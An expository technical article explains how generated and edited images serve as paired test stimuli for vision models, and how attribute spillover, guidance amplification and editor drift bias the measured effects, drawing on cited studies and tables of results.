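# Generated images as test stimuli for vision models: where they drift, how drift biases results, and how it is checked

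## How a generated image is used to test a vision model

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns an output, such as a class label, a score between 0 and 1, a box around a pedestrian or, in a vision-language model, an answer in words. Developers fit these models to large collections of images, and the models often pick up cues that nobody meant them to use. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, gives a picture a higher score for "teacher" when the background is a classroom. They also found that YOLOv8, an object detector for driving scenes, gave pedestrians higher scores when a crosswalk was in view. They call this attribute reliance, a term that here covers any dependence of a model's output on an attribute,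 intended or not. Benchmark accuracy tends not to reveal this reliance, because the cue and the object appear together in most photographs.

Researchers can test a vision model by using an image generator or editor to change one property of a picture while trying to keep the rest the same. They then check whether the model's output changes.

### The paired test

The experimenter picks a subject model, which is the vision model under test, and a target attribute, which is the property to change. Say the subject model is a vase detector and the target attribute is flowers in the vase. The experimenter generates two images of the same vase. The one with flowers is the stimulus, and the one without is the control image. The shape and glaze of the vase, the table, the light and the camera angle are non-target attributes, which should stay the same. The subject model scores both images, and the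 experimenter credits the difference in scores to the flowers.

Li and colleagues built a vase detector of this kind for a benchmark of 130 models, each deliberately built with a known reliance. After detecting a vase, it lowers its score if a second model detects no flowers. The scores below are fictional, but a detector like this could produce them.

| Vase | Stimulus (flowers) | Control image (no flowers) | Difference |
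|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The measured effect is the average of the last column, 0.38. Writing *f* for the subject model's output, *s*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ for the stimulus and control image of pair *i*, and *n* for the number of pairs:

measured effect = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ [ *f*(*s*ᵢ) − *f*(*c*ᵢ) ]

A variant in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) searches for the edit strength that changes the model's output most, then averages the absolute value of the change across images. Increases on some images therefore cannot cancel decreases on others, but the score does not show whether the attribute raises or lowers the output. It is also closer to a worst case than to the effect of a fixed edit.

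A vision-language model outputs answers, so there may be no scores to subtract. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question about a picture, ask what the answer is based on, edit that feature and repeat the question. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield, the tyres and windshield are still enough after the headlights are removed, even though the model may well have used the headlights the first time. So Ding and colleagues count an inconsistent response as evidence against the model's explanation, and a consistent one only as a failure to find fault with it.

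In the rest of this account, "attribution" means crediting a result to something in the image, as in crediting the 0.38 to flowers. In computer vision, the word often refers instead to a heat map (or saliency map) over the pixels of one image that highlights the regions associated with a prediction. A heat map of the vase picture might highlight the flowers. That would show the experimenter where to look, but the detector could be responding to flowers as such, to a patch of saturated colour, or to anything tall that sticks out of a vase. A paired test can distinguish these possibilities, for instance by using a stimulus with dry twigs in place of the flowers.

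The 0.38 can be attributed entirely to the flowers only if the stimulus and the control image differ in nothing else that the subject model responds to. Suppose the generator also changed the vase from clear glass to painted ceramic when it added the flowers. If the detector responds more strongly to ceramic, some of the 0.38 is due to the ceramic, and the table doesn't show how much.

The two images don't have to match pixel for pixel outside the flowers. A shadow can move without harm if the detector ignores shadows. Unintended differences that occur at random in either image also tend to average out over many pairs, but a difference that appears every time the flowers are added does not. However, the experimenter can't tell which differences are harmless without knowing what the detector responds to, which is what the test is meant to find out. From here on, "drift" means any departure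 of a generated image from what the experimenter intended, whether an extra change or a missing one.

### Why photographs alone are not enough

A vision model can also be tested without a generator, by collecting photographs, sorting them by the attribute of interest and comparing the model's errors across the groups. The best-known study of this type illustrates the difficulty with this method.

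*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) introduced the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries with many women in parliament and with majority skin types at opposite ends of the scale, so the set is fairly balanced by gender and skin type: 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. Pose and lighting vary little. On these portraits, three commercial gender classifiers of the time misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

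This is solid evidence of unequal performance, but it doesn't show which attribute causes the errors, because the darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women in the portraits differ in more than their skin. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) assembled a close copy of the benchmark with 1,204 portraits and labelled the women's hair length. They found that 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. IBM's classifier was right for 75% of the darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. Of the 33 darker-skinned women it misclassified as men, 29 had short hair.

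The 46% is doubtful. The same paper reports accuracy of 90% on lighter-skinned women with short hair, 99.5% on those with long hair and 98.5% overall, which is possible only if about one in ten has short hair. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) made their own copy of the benchmark for *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* and report almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair, which fits one in ten better than 46%. With either figure, hair length correlates with skin colour in these portraits, probably more strongly than 72% against 46% suggests.

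Sorting the portraits by skin tone and hair length shows more errors for short hair within each skin group, and more for darker skin within each hair length. This doesn't establish that either attribute causes the errors, because make-up, age and face shape may vary along with either.

Muthukumar and colleagues therefore altered the photographs, lightening the skin of the darker-skinned women by shifting its brightness and leaving everything else unchanged. Changing skin colour alone had little effect. For 86.6% of the women, the classifier's score moved by no more than 0.1, and only 5 of 212 went from wrong to right. A slower and more realistic recolouring method corrected 9. They wrote that changing a hairstyle while keeping the rest of the face was too challenging, so they cropped the hair out of the pictures and trained new classifiers on the faces alone. The gap between darker-skinned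 and lighter-skinned women remained, and one of these classifiers got 66% of the darker-skinned women and 80% of the lighter-skinned women right.

The cropping experiment shows that a classifier can have the gap without any information about hair, but it doesn't show that visible hair had no effect on IBM's classifier. Testing that requires images of the same face with short and long hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues later generated such images, and in their experiment the errors on women varied with hair length but showed no consistent pattern with skin tone.

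Collecting a better-balanced set of photographs may be practical for two or three attributes. Luo and colleagues point out that longer lists produce too many combinations. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 kinds of picture, some of which a photographer will seldom come across. Balancing the listed attributes also doesn't ensure balance on those that nobody thought to list. For example, hair length remained unbalanced in a benchmark whose makers had carefully balanced gender and skin type.

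### Moving a latent vector

The older way of generating the pair uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is two neural networks trained against each other. One is trained to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real photographs. After training, the experimenter keeps only the first, the generator *G*, which turns a latent vector **z**, a list of some hundreds of numbers, into an image *G*(**z**). Nearby vectors give similar images, and there is often a direction **v** in which moving changes mostly one attribute. In the simplest version, the control image is *G*(**z**) and the stimulus is *G*(**z** + α**v**), where α sets how far to move.

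The hard part is finding **v**. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 5,000 faces, had people rate them for hair length, skin tone and other attributes, and fitted a linear model that predicts each rating from the face's vector. For hair length, **v** is the direction in which the predicted rating rises fastest. Luo and colleagues needed no ratings. They subtracted CLIP's numerical representation of "a face" from its representation of "a face with eyeglasses" and translated the difference into a change in the generator's internal settings, discarding the settings that barely moved.

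This method keeps the generator and every component of **z** at right angles to **v** fixed, but it does not control what else changes in the image as **z** moves along **v**. No entry in the vector controls only hair, so a step towards longer hair can also change the jaw. A GAN of this kind can also depict only a narrow range of subjects. Luo and colleagues used one for human faces and another for animal faces, and a vase on a kitchen table would need a third.

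### Generating from two prompts

Later work mostly uses models that take text. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate an image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a written prompt. The experimenter writes two prompts, such as "a photo of a vase with flowers" and "a photo of an empty vase", and generates images from both.

The image generator and the prompts' shared wording stay fixed, as does the starting noise if the experimenter reuses it. Anything the prompts don't mention can vary, which for a vase means its shape, the room, the light and the distance. Two such images are rarely a pair in the sense of the vase table, so experimenters usually compare groups. When Li and colleagues check a conclusion, a language model writes ten prompts for images with the attribute and ten for images without it, and deliberately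 varies the rest. The inference is then valid only if the groups don't differ systematically, apart from the target attribute, in anything that the subject model responds to.

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, give an example of how this goes wrong. They tested whether a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, still recognises plates that lie in the grass. They prompted the diffusion model Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and the classifier got 2% of the images right. This result overstates the effect of grass, because plates in ImageNet usually have food on them and almost all the plates that Stable Diffusion drew were empty. Vendrow and colleagues then had the diffusion model learn a new "word" for plates from the ImageNet photographs, and used it in the prompts to get plates like those in the dataset.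 In the new images, grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%, while empty plates generated with the same word lowered it to 6%.

The choice of control image matters as much as the prompt here. Stable Diffusion also drew empty plates for the plain prompt "a photo of a plate". If those images had been the controls, the plates would have been empty in both sets, and the effect of the emptiness would not have been attributed to grass. The experiment would still have been a poor one, because a classifier that fails on nearly every control image has little accuracy left to lose when grass is added.

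### Editing an existing image by instruction

Instruction editors take an image and a sentence and return a changed image. Ding and colleagues used two current ones, FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, for edits such as turning a red traffic light green in a driving scene. The control image can be a real photograph, including clutter that no one would describe in a prompt, which makes the method attractive for testing a model on the kind of picture it will be used on.

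The editor typically redraws the whole image, so any part of it can change. The original image guides the result, but non-target attributes stay fixed mostly because the experimenter's instructions ask for it. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), the language model that writes instructions for the editor Qwen-Image-3.0 is instructed to change only one object or attribute and keep everything else "pixel-familiar". Editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images (86.6%). Because the editor may still change other parts of the image, Ding and colleagues check every edited image for changes outside the target region before they use it.

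When the control is an untouched photograph, the two images also differ because only the stimulus has passed through an image model. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) addresses this by sending the unedited pictures through the same model, with an instruction to reproduce the scene with the same object, background, lighting and camera angle. Both images then come from the same process, but the control can now drift too.

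## Attributes that change together in the generator

An image generator reproduces which attributes tend to occur together in its training images. If most of the long-haired people in those images are women, most of the long-haired people it generates will be women too, and an edit that lengthens someone's hair will often make the face look more feminine. From here on, "spillover" means a change to a non-target attribute that accompanies the requested change.

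This spillover goes in the same direction across pairs, so averaging over many pairs doesn't remove it. It also tends to affect the very attributes the experimenter wants to separate, because those attributes were correlated in the photographs the generator learned from.

### Why two attributes share a direction

Balakrishnan and colleagues took the directions for their edits from linear models fitted to people's ratings of generated faces. They paid for ratings rather than run an existing classifier on the faces, because any correlations that the classifier had learned would have ended up in the directions. For attribute *j*, the model is

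*a*ⱼ(**z**) = **n**ⱼ · **z** + *b*ⱼ

Here *a*ⱼ is the predicted rating and *b*ⱼ is a constant. The dot product **n**ⱼ · **z** multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The vector **n**ⱼ is the normal, perpendicular to the surfaces on which the predicted rating stays the same. To vary attribute *j*, Balakrishnan and colleagues start from a face in the middle of the scale and move **z** in even steps along **n**ⱼ, in both directions.

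Now take a second attribute *k*, with both normals scaled to length 1. A step of length α along **n**ⱼ changes the predicted rating for *k* by

**n**ₖ · (**z** + α**n**ⱼ) − **n**ₖ · **z** = α(**n**ₖ · **n**ⱼ)

Attribute *k* stays the same only if the dot product of the two normals is zero. For example, if the normals for hair length and femininity have a dot product of 0.6, a step that raises predicted hair length by 1 also raises predicted femininity by 0.6.

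The correlation in the training images leads directly to this overlap. In many GANs, the entries of **z** are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the correlation between two predicted ratings across randomly generated faces equals **n**ₖ · **n**ⱼ. If the generator has learned from the training images that long hair and femininity go together, and the linear models predict the ratings well, the two normals can't be at right angles.

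Balakrishnan and colleagues moved the vector in an intermediate "style space" of their generator, StyleGAN2, because it separated the attributes better. In this space, the entries aren't independent and the equality is no longer exact. Shortening the hair along the normal for hair length still made the faces look more masculine.

### Removing the overlap

The usual correction is orthogonalisation, which replaces a normal with a direction at right angles to the other normals. For two attributes it is

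**v**₁ = **n**₁ − (**n**₁ · **n**₂)**n**₂

The subtracted term is the part of **n**₁ that points along **n**₂. With an overlap of 0.6, **v**₁ · **n**₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so moving along **v**₁ leaves predicted femininity unchanged. The hair still gets longer, but the same change in predicted hair length requires moving 1.25 times as far. With an overlap of 0.95, it would require moving 3.2 times as far. A step that long can take **z** into a region that the GAN rarely sampled in training, where the image may change in other ways or look wrong. The correction is therefore least dependable for the most strongly correlated attributes.

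With three or more attributes, subtracting the other normals one at a time fails if they overlap with each other, because removing the part along **n**₃ can bring back some of **n**₂. The experimenter has to remove everything that the other normals span at once:

**v**ⱼ = **n**ⱼ − *N*(*N*ᵀ*N*)⁻¹*N*ᵀ**n**ⱼ

where *N* is the matrix with the other normals as its columns. Balakrishnan and colleagues state the same condition more simply: **v**ⱼ must be at right angles to every normal except its own. With these directions, shortening the hair had little visible effect on perceived gender. Skin-tone edits looked much the same with and without the correction, which suggests that skin tone overlapped little with the other attributes in this generator.

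Some correlation can remain, because the correction only holds the linear models' predictions constant. The real relation between **z** and the image is nonlinear, so a direction that doesn't change the predicted gender may still make a particular face look more masculine. In one example from Balakrishnan and colleagues, human raters saw a man in an image that should have shown a woman.

Orthogonalisation also can't hold an attribute constant if that attribute has no normal. Balakrishnan and colleagues came to suspect that earrings influenced the gender classifiers they were testing, but they had not asked anyone to rate earrings. Orthogonalisation can fail even when an attribute has a normal. The researchers had fitted models for facial hair and make-up, but both remained unevenly distributed between men and women in the final images. They therefore also had people rate every test image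 to measure the remaining correlation.

Facial hair and make-up may be impossible to separate fully from perceived gender, because people partly use them to judge gender in a photograph. It isn't clear what an image would look like if the person's perceived gender changed but every cue to it stayed the same.

### A smiling classifier that responded to beards and lipstick

In *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier that labels faces as smiling or not smiling. They trained both the classifier and their GAN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. The classifier labeled 89% of test photographs correctly.

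They also trained an encoder, a network that estimates the latent vector of an existing photograph, so that they could use CelebA's labels instead of collecting ratings. For each attribute, they took 800 vectors from photographs with the attribute and 800 from photographs without it, and fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups. They used the normal to the classifier's boundary as the attribute's direction. Smiling is correlated with several other labels in CelebA, so they included the same share of smiling faces in both groups to prevent the direction from also changing the smile. They balanced the label "Male" in the same way.

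Next they generated random faces, moved each by one unit along a direction, and counted how often the smiling classifier changed its answer. The percentages below are shares of the faces that started with the first answer.

| Direction | From smiling to not smiling | From not smiling to smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
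| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Young | 7.0% | 2.6% |

These flips are evidence of bias only if the smile stays the same. If the goatee direction also flattened the mouth, the classifier would be right to change its answer. Denton and colleagues therefore required that moving along a direction not alter the perceived smile, and checked this by looking at the images. Expressions seemed constant along most directions, including those for youth, stubble and heavy make-up. The direction for high cheekbones visibly changed the mouth, so they drew no conclusion from it.

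The researchers relied only on their own inspection, which could have missed small changes, and left a larger study with human participants for later. If a face scores just below the classifier's threshold, a slight lift at the corners of the mouth is enough to push it over, and such faces may account for most of a 12% flip rate.

Even if the smile never changed, it isn't clear which other attribute caused the flips. Denton and colleagues saw that the make-up direction sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair, despite the balancing. Every row of the table except "Young" could be explained by the classifier reporting a smile more readily when a face looks feminine. Its errors on real photographs also fit this explanation. It missed 11.2% of the smiles on faces labelled "Male" and 5.0% of those on other faces, and it wrongly reported a smile on 11.9% and 16.5% of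 the unsmiling faces, respectively. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier relied on something other than the smile, but weak evidence that it relied on lipstick.

Denton and colleagues chose not to move faces along a "Male" direction because they expected it to alter a set of features that viewers read as signs of gender, and they thought publishing the results could reinforce stereotypes. They recommended limiting edits to fairly objective facial characteristics, such as a beard. Even then, the generator may change other attributes too, as the make-up direction shows.

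### How guidance strengthens attributes that nobody changed

Diffusion models also learn correlations from their training images, and a widely used setting adds a second source of spillover. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the current image twice, once with a description *c* of the desired image and once without a description. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

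guided noise = ε(∅) + ω[ε(*c*) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(*c*) is the prediction with the description, ε(∅) is the prediction without it, and ω is the guidance weight. With ω = 1, the result is ε(*c*). Experimenters often choose a higher weight because the requested change would otherwise be too faint.

Because *c* describes the whole image, guidance also strengthens attributes that should stay the same. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, using diffusion models that take a short list of attributes instead of a written prompt. To edit a photograph, they run the denoising process backwards to find starting noise that approximately reproduces it, change one entry in the list, and denoise again with guidance. To make an older man smile, the new list is "smiling, male, not young". One weight applies to the whole list, so guidance pushes the image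 towards a more masculine face and a more advanced age as well as a clearer smile.

In terms of probability, guidance roughly amounts to drawing images *x* from

*p*(*x*) · *p*(*c* | *x*)^ω

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image without a description and *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the description fits the image. Imagine two candidate images that are equally likely without a description and have equally clear smiles. The first looks male with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. If the list contains "male" and the attributes are independent given the image, the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second at ω = 1. At ω = 3 it is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as likely, although the experimenter only asked for a smile. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification.

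The test covered 1,000 faces, 1,500 chest X-rays and 1,000 mammograms. For each type of image, a separate classifier predicted the intended value of every attribute from the edited images. The scores are AUROC values, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. A higher score for an unedited attribute means its existing value has become more pronounced. For example, young faces look younger and old faces look older. The table gives the change in points relative to the same edit at ω = 1. The third column gives results for a single weight of 3.0, and the fourth for a method with separate weights.

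| Requested change | Attribute measured | One weight | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile (faces) | Smile | +12.3 | +13.1 |
| Smile (faces) | Age | +11.7 | −1.0 |
| Smile (faces) | Gender | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Age (faces) | Age | +15.4 | +25.3 |
| Age (faces) | Smile | +11.0 | −0.8 |
| Age (faces) | Gender | +4.2 | −5.7 |
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | Fluid | +17.8 | +18.8 |
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | Race | +15.5 | +1.0 |
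| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | Sex | +5.3 | +0.6 |
| Breast density (mammograms) | Density | +34.4 | +35.2 |
| Breast density (mammograms) | Skin markers | +5.3 | −1.3 |

With one weight, asking for a smile strengthened the signs of age almost as much as it strengthened the smile. The small changes for gender and sex are misleading because those scores had little room to rise. In the smile edits, gender rose from 96.9 to 99.9. Xia and colleagues' summary of the X-ray results also understates the problem. It gives 5.3 points as the average change in the attributes that should have stayed the same, but that is the change for sex alone. With race included, the average is 10.4.

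The mammograms show that this spillover doesn't require a correlation in the training data. The skin markers are small circles stuck to the breast before the scan, and their presence barely correlates with breast density in the dataset (−0.04). Yet strong guidance towards a different density made the markers more pronounced, and in one example the edit added circles.

Amplification can also add attributes that aren't on the model's list. When Xia and colleagues asked only for a smile, one face also became older and acquired glasses. Glasses were not among the three listed attributes, so they may have come with the exaggerated age. If so, guidance strengthened age, which nobody had changed, and the glasses appeared because they correlate with age in the training data.

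The control image determines how much of the exaggeration in age enters the measured effect. All of it enters if the control is the untouched photograph. If the experimenter regenerates the control with the same weight and the original list, the control's age is exaggerated too, and part of the difference cancels.

### Giving each group of attributes its own weight

The method in the last column of the table splits the list into the attributes that should change, *c*₁, and those that should not, *c*₂. The network makes a separate prediction for each group, with the other group blanked out:

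guided noise = ε(∅) + ω₁[ε(*c*₁) − ε(∅)] + ω₂[ε(*c*₂) − ε(∅)]

Xia and colleagues set ω₁ to 3.0 and ω₂ to 1.2. Using two weights needs three predictions per step instead of two, but no retraining. In every edit in the table, the target attribute changed at least as much as with one weight, and most of the amplification of unedited attributes disappeared. Two newer forms of guidance, CFG++ and APG, also amplified unedited attributes, and separate weights reduced that amplification too.

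Xia and colleagues chose an ω₂ of 1.2 by experiment. With ω₁ at 2.5 and ω₂ at 1.0, age edits lowered the gender score by 9.8 points and the smile score by 4.1, so the strong push on age was weakening the other two attributes. Raising ω₂ strengthens them again, so the value of 1.2 works partly by offsetting one error with another. At 1.2, gender was still down by 3.8 points and smile was up by 1.0. At 1.5, gender was up by 0.7 and smile by 4.9. None of the weights they tried kept both constant. Because these scores describe a whole set of images, a change near zero doesn't mean that each face kept its attributes.

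Even with separate weights, editing age lowered the gender score by 5.7 points and editing gender lowered the age score by 3.9, while no other unedited attribute moved by more than 1.5. Age and gender are also the pair with a notable correlation in the face dataset, where men are less often labelled young (−0.33). Xia and colleagues regard this correlation as an accident of the dataset and treat the two attributes as independent, but their model may well have learned it. If so, separate weights remove most of the spillover that guidance adds but leave the spillover that comes from the training data.

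The method also needs a model that takes attributes as separate inputs, and an experimenter who knows which attributes belong together. Xia and colleagues trained their own small models on faces of 64 × 64 pixels and medical images of 192 × 192. Most current tests use editors that take a written instruction, which has no separate input for age that an experimenter could turn down. The size of the effect may be quite different in those editors.

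### Dark patches on women's chins

Ageing edits can spill over into other attributes. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, examined edits from ACE, a 2023 method that alters a photograph until a classifier's output changes. When ACE changed the output from "young" to "old", some of the women ended up with dark patches on their chins. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. The edit apparently added a trace of beard to the women's faces, though the cause is not certain.

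In an ordinary paired test, such a patch is drift. The experimenter asked only for an older woman, but the image also has a shadow on her chin, so any change in the subject model's output could be due to the age or the shadow. ACE, however, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction moves the subject model towards the new answer, and uses a diffusion model to filter out meaningless noise. The patch may therefore have come from the subject model. If the subject model treats a dark chin as a sign of age, even on a woman, the patch is a case of attribute reliance, which the test should find.

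Qiao and colleagues want to keep such changes out of the pictures because they consider them unhelpful as explanations, even when the classifier relies on them. Their method, CECAS, tries to separate the features that determine the label from those that merely accompany it, then penalises edits that alter the accompanying ones. When they strengthened the penalty on smile edits, fewer edits changed the classifier's answer. They conclude that many of the edits that succeeded under a weak penalty did so by altering the accompanying features. Someone auditing the classifier therefore has reason to leave the penalty off, or at least to run the test with and without it. To test the effect of the chin directly, an auditor could darken it in photographs of women without ageing them and see whether the classifier's answer moves towards "old".

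CECAS also restricts where the picture can change. It makes a second edit with a penalty on the total change in pixels, then builds a mask from the areas that still differ clearly from the original, widened slightly. CECAS restores the original photograph outside the mask, and the diffusion model smooths the border. A mask like this can protect the background of a portrait, but not a non-target attribute in the same pixels as the target. For example, ageing affects the skin of the whole face, so a mask for an age edit would include the chin.

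Qiao and colleagues counted how many non-target attributes changed per face on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA. Age edits changed an average of 5.73 with ACE and 5.33 with CECAS, so the penalty and the mask together prevented only 0.4 changes per face. Smile edits changed fewer than half as many, averaging 2.76 with ACE and 2.42 with CECAS.

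## Editing models that miss the requested change or alter other things

An instruction editor asked to put flowers in a vase may return the picture with the vase still empty. It may also add the flowers but turn the clear glass into painted ceramic. The empty vase is a failure of compliance, which from here on means whether the requested change appears in the image. The ceramic is an example of spillover, meaning changes that were not requested. The two need separate measurements because an editor that returned every photograph untouched would have no spillover, and one that made every requested change could still redraw faces it was not asked to edit.

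### Why a small edit can change the whole picture

How redrawing the whole picture leads to spillover is easiest to see in an older method, SDEdit, which begins by mixing the photograph *x*₀ with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · ε

The number *a*ₜ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the photograph remains. A diffusion model then removes the noise, guided by a description of the desired picture. The noise covers the whole photograph, including the parts that should stay the same. It hides fine detail first, such as the texture of skin, and the model replaces that detail with something plausible. Adding more noise allows a larger requested change, but it also allows larger changes to the rest of the photograph.

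Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, used SDEdit with little noise on a standard set of existing pictures. Their method for improving compliance, TrailMix, runs four denoising processes side by side and favours those whose previews best match the request. With the diffusion model SDXL, it still made the requested change in only 13.6% of the pictures. When SDXL had generated the original picture, they could rerun the whole process from the same noise with a new description, and TrailMix succeeded 97.8% of the time. The two sets contain different edits, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap probably comes from how much of the picture the model could redraw.

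Instruction editors usually start from pure noise and take the photograph as an additional input. Qwen-Image-Edit, for example, passes the photograph through a vision-language model, which extracts its content, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses its appearance into a smaller set of numbers. Another network generates the new picture from both outputs and the instruction. No step copies the original pixels, so the editor has to reproduce even the parts that should stay the same. Where the inputs leave a detail unspecified, it tends to add whatever usually accompanied such a request in its training images.

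Skin colour in a picture depends on the lighting, so it changes easily when an edit introduces a new setting. An editor that moves someone from a dim room to a bright office may lighten the face without changing the person's complexion. Framing can change to make room for a requested object. A wheelchair doesn't fit into a close-up of a face, so the editor must either widen the view or leave the wheelchair out. Some editors also return a fixed format. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, every edited picture was 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so any photograph that wasn't square changed in framing or proportions.

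### An audit of edited portraits

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editors treat portraits of different people alike. It used three publicly downloadable editors, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. The 84 source portraits came from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. There was one portrait for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied 20 instructions to each portrait, which gave 5,040 edited images in total.

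Ten of the instructions assign an occupation, such as senior executive, kindergarten teacher, cleaner or fashion model. The other ten involve ageing, disability, poverty and similar circumstances. One is to make the person thirty years older, and another is to place the person where free meals are being handed out. None mentions race, skin tone or gender, although one places the person in an area reserved for pregnancy, which may suggest a change of gender if the portrait is of a man. The instructions are broad, so the model has to change much of the picture to follow them. The one for the executive, for example, specifies formal business attire, a confident posture and a composed expression.

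Two vision-language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each output with its source and scored it on five scales from 1 to 5. For edit success, 5 means a complete edit, and Seo and colleagues counted a score of 2 or below as a missing edit. For race and gender, 1 means no change and 3 means an ambiguous change, and they counted a score of 3 or above as a change. For skin tone and age, 3 is neutral. A skin-tone score of 4 means slightly lighter, and 5 means lighter by at least two shades.

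| Editor | Edit mostly or fully made | Edit missing or minimal | Race change, all portraits | Race change, Indian portraits | Race change, White portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 92.0% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 18.5% | 1.3% |
| Step1X-Edit | 74.2% | 21.6% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 93.9% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 1.7% |

FLUX.2-dev made the requested change far more often than Step1X-Edit, but it also changed the person's apparent race more often. Across the three editors, 14% of edits to Indian portraits changed apparent race, compared with 1% of edits to White portraits. The group with the highest rate differed by editor (Indian for FLUX.2-dev, Black for Step1X-Edit, Southeast Asian for Qwen-Image-Edit), but White portraits had the lowest rate for all three.

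Skin lightening was much more common, appearing in 62% to 71% of outputs depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White portraits. Since even White faces often came out lighter, part of the effect may be brighter lighting. Pale faces also have less room to become lighter, which could explain some of the gap between groups.

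The scoring rule inflates the lightening rates because, when the judges differ by one point, it averages their scores and rounds up. A 3 and a 4 become a 4, which counts as lightening, while a 2 and a 3 become a 3, which counts as no change. The rule treats all groups alike, so it is less likely to explain the gap between them. A more serious concern is that the judges received the person's race, gender and age along with the pictures, and these labels may have influenced what they reported.

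The human ratings help address that concern. Seo and colleagues recruited 30 people online to rate 500 of the outputs on the same scales, with three people rating each output. (The same people also rated 500 outputs from a follow-up experiment.) The table compares average scores on the 500 outputs.

| Editor | Edit success: judges | Edit success: people | Skin tone: judges | Skin tone: people | Race change: judges | Race change: people |
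|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.22 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.90 | 2.97 | 3.46 | 3.18 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.60 | 4.12 | 3.59 | 3.19 | 1.42 | 1.45 |

People saw lightening too, but only about a third as much, measured from the neutral score of 3. Their skin-tone scores differed significantly between racial groups (*p* < 0.001) and between White and other portraits (*p* = 0.020). The racial gap in lightening is therefore fairly well supported, but the 62% to 71% is probably too high. The gap in race change is less well supported. People and judges gave similar averages, but Seo and colleagues compare the human scores between groups only for skin tone, and they do not report how often a person and a judge agreed about the same picture. Each racial group has only 12 faces, with different lighting, backgrounds and clothes, so some of the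 differences may come from those particular photographs.

People also scored compliance more strictly than the judges did, so the editors probably missed more edits than the judges' scores indicate. Compliance with some instructions is hard to score. One asks for a need for medical care to be "implied through subtle visual cues rather than overt medical equipment", and an editor that follows it closely may produce a picture that looks unedited.

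In the follow-up experiment, Seo and colleagues put a description of the face, such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones", before the instruction. They report that this lowered FLUX.2-dev's race-change score by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian portraits and 0.06 for White portraits. These figures can't be averages over all the outputs. FLUX.2-dev averaged 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so its average score could fall by at most 0.62, but the reported reductions average 0.87 across the seven groups, which were about equally large. Perhaps the figures cover only portraits whose apparent race had shifted. The descriptions also lowered edit success by an average of 0.43 points, so describing at length what to preserve may reduce unwanted changes but weaken the edit.

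A supplementary test with 50 sentences about occupations is weak evidence of spillover. FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit produced the stereotypical gender in 84% and 86% of cases, respectively. However, most of the sentences contain a pronoun that matches the stereotype, as in "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases." An editor that depicts this lawyer as a man may just be following the instruction.

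### Counting extra changes to hair, hats and glasses

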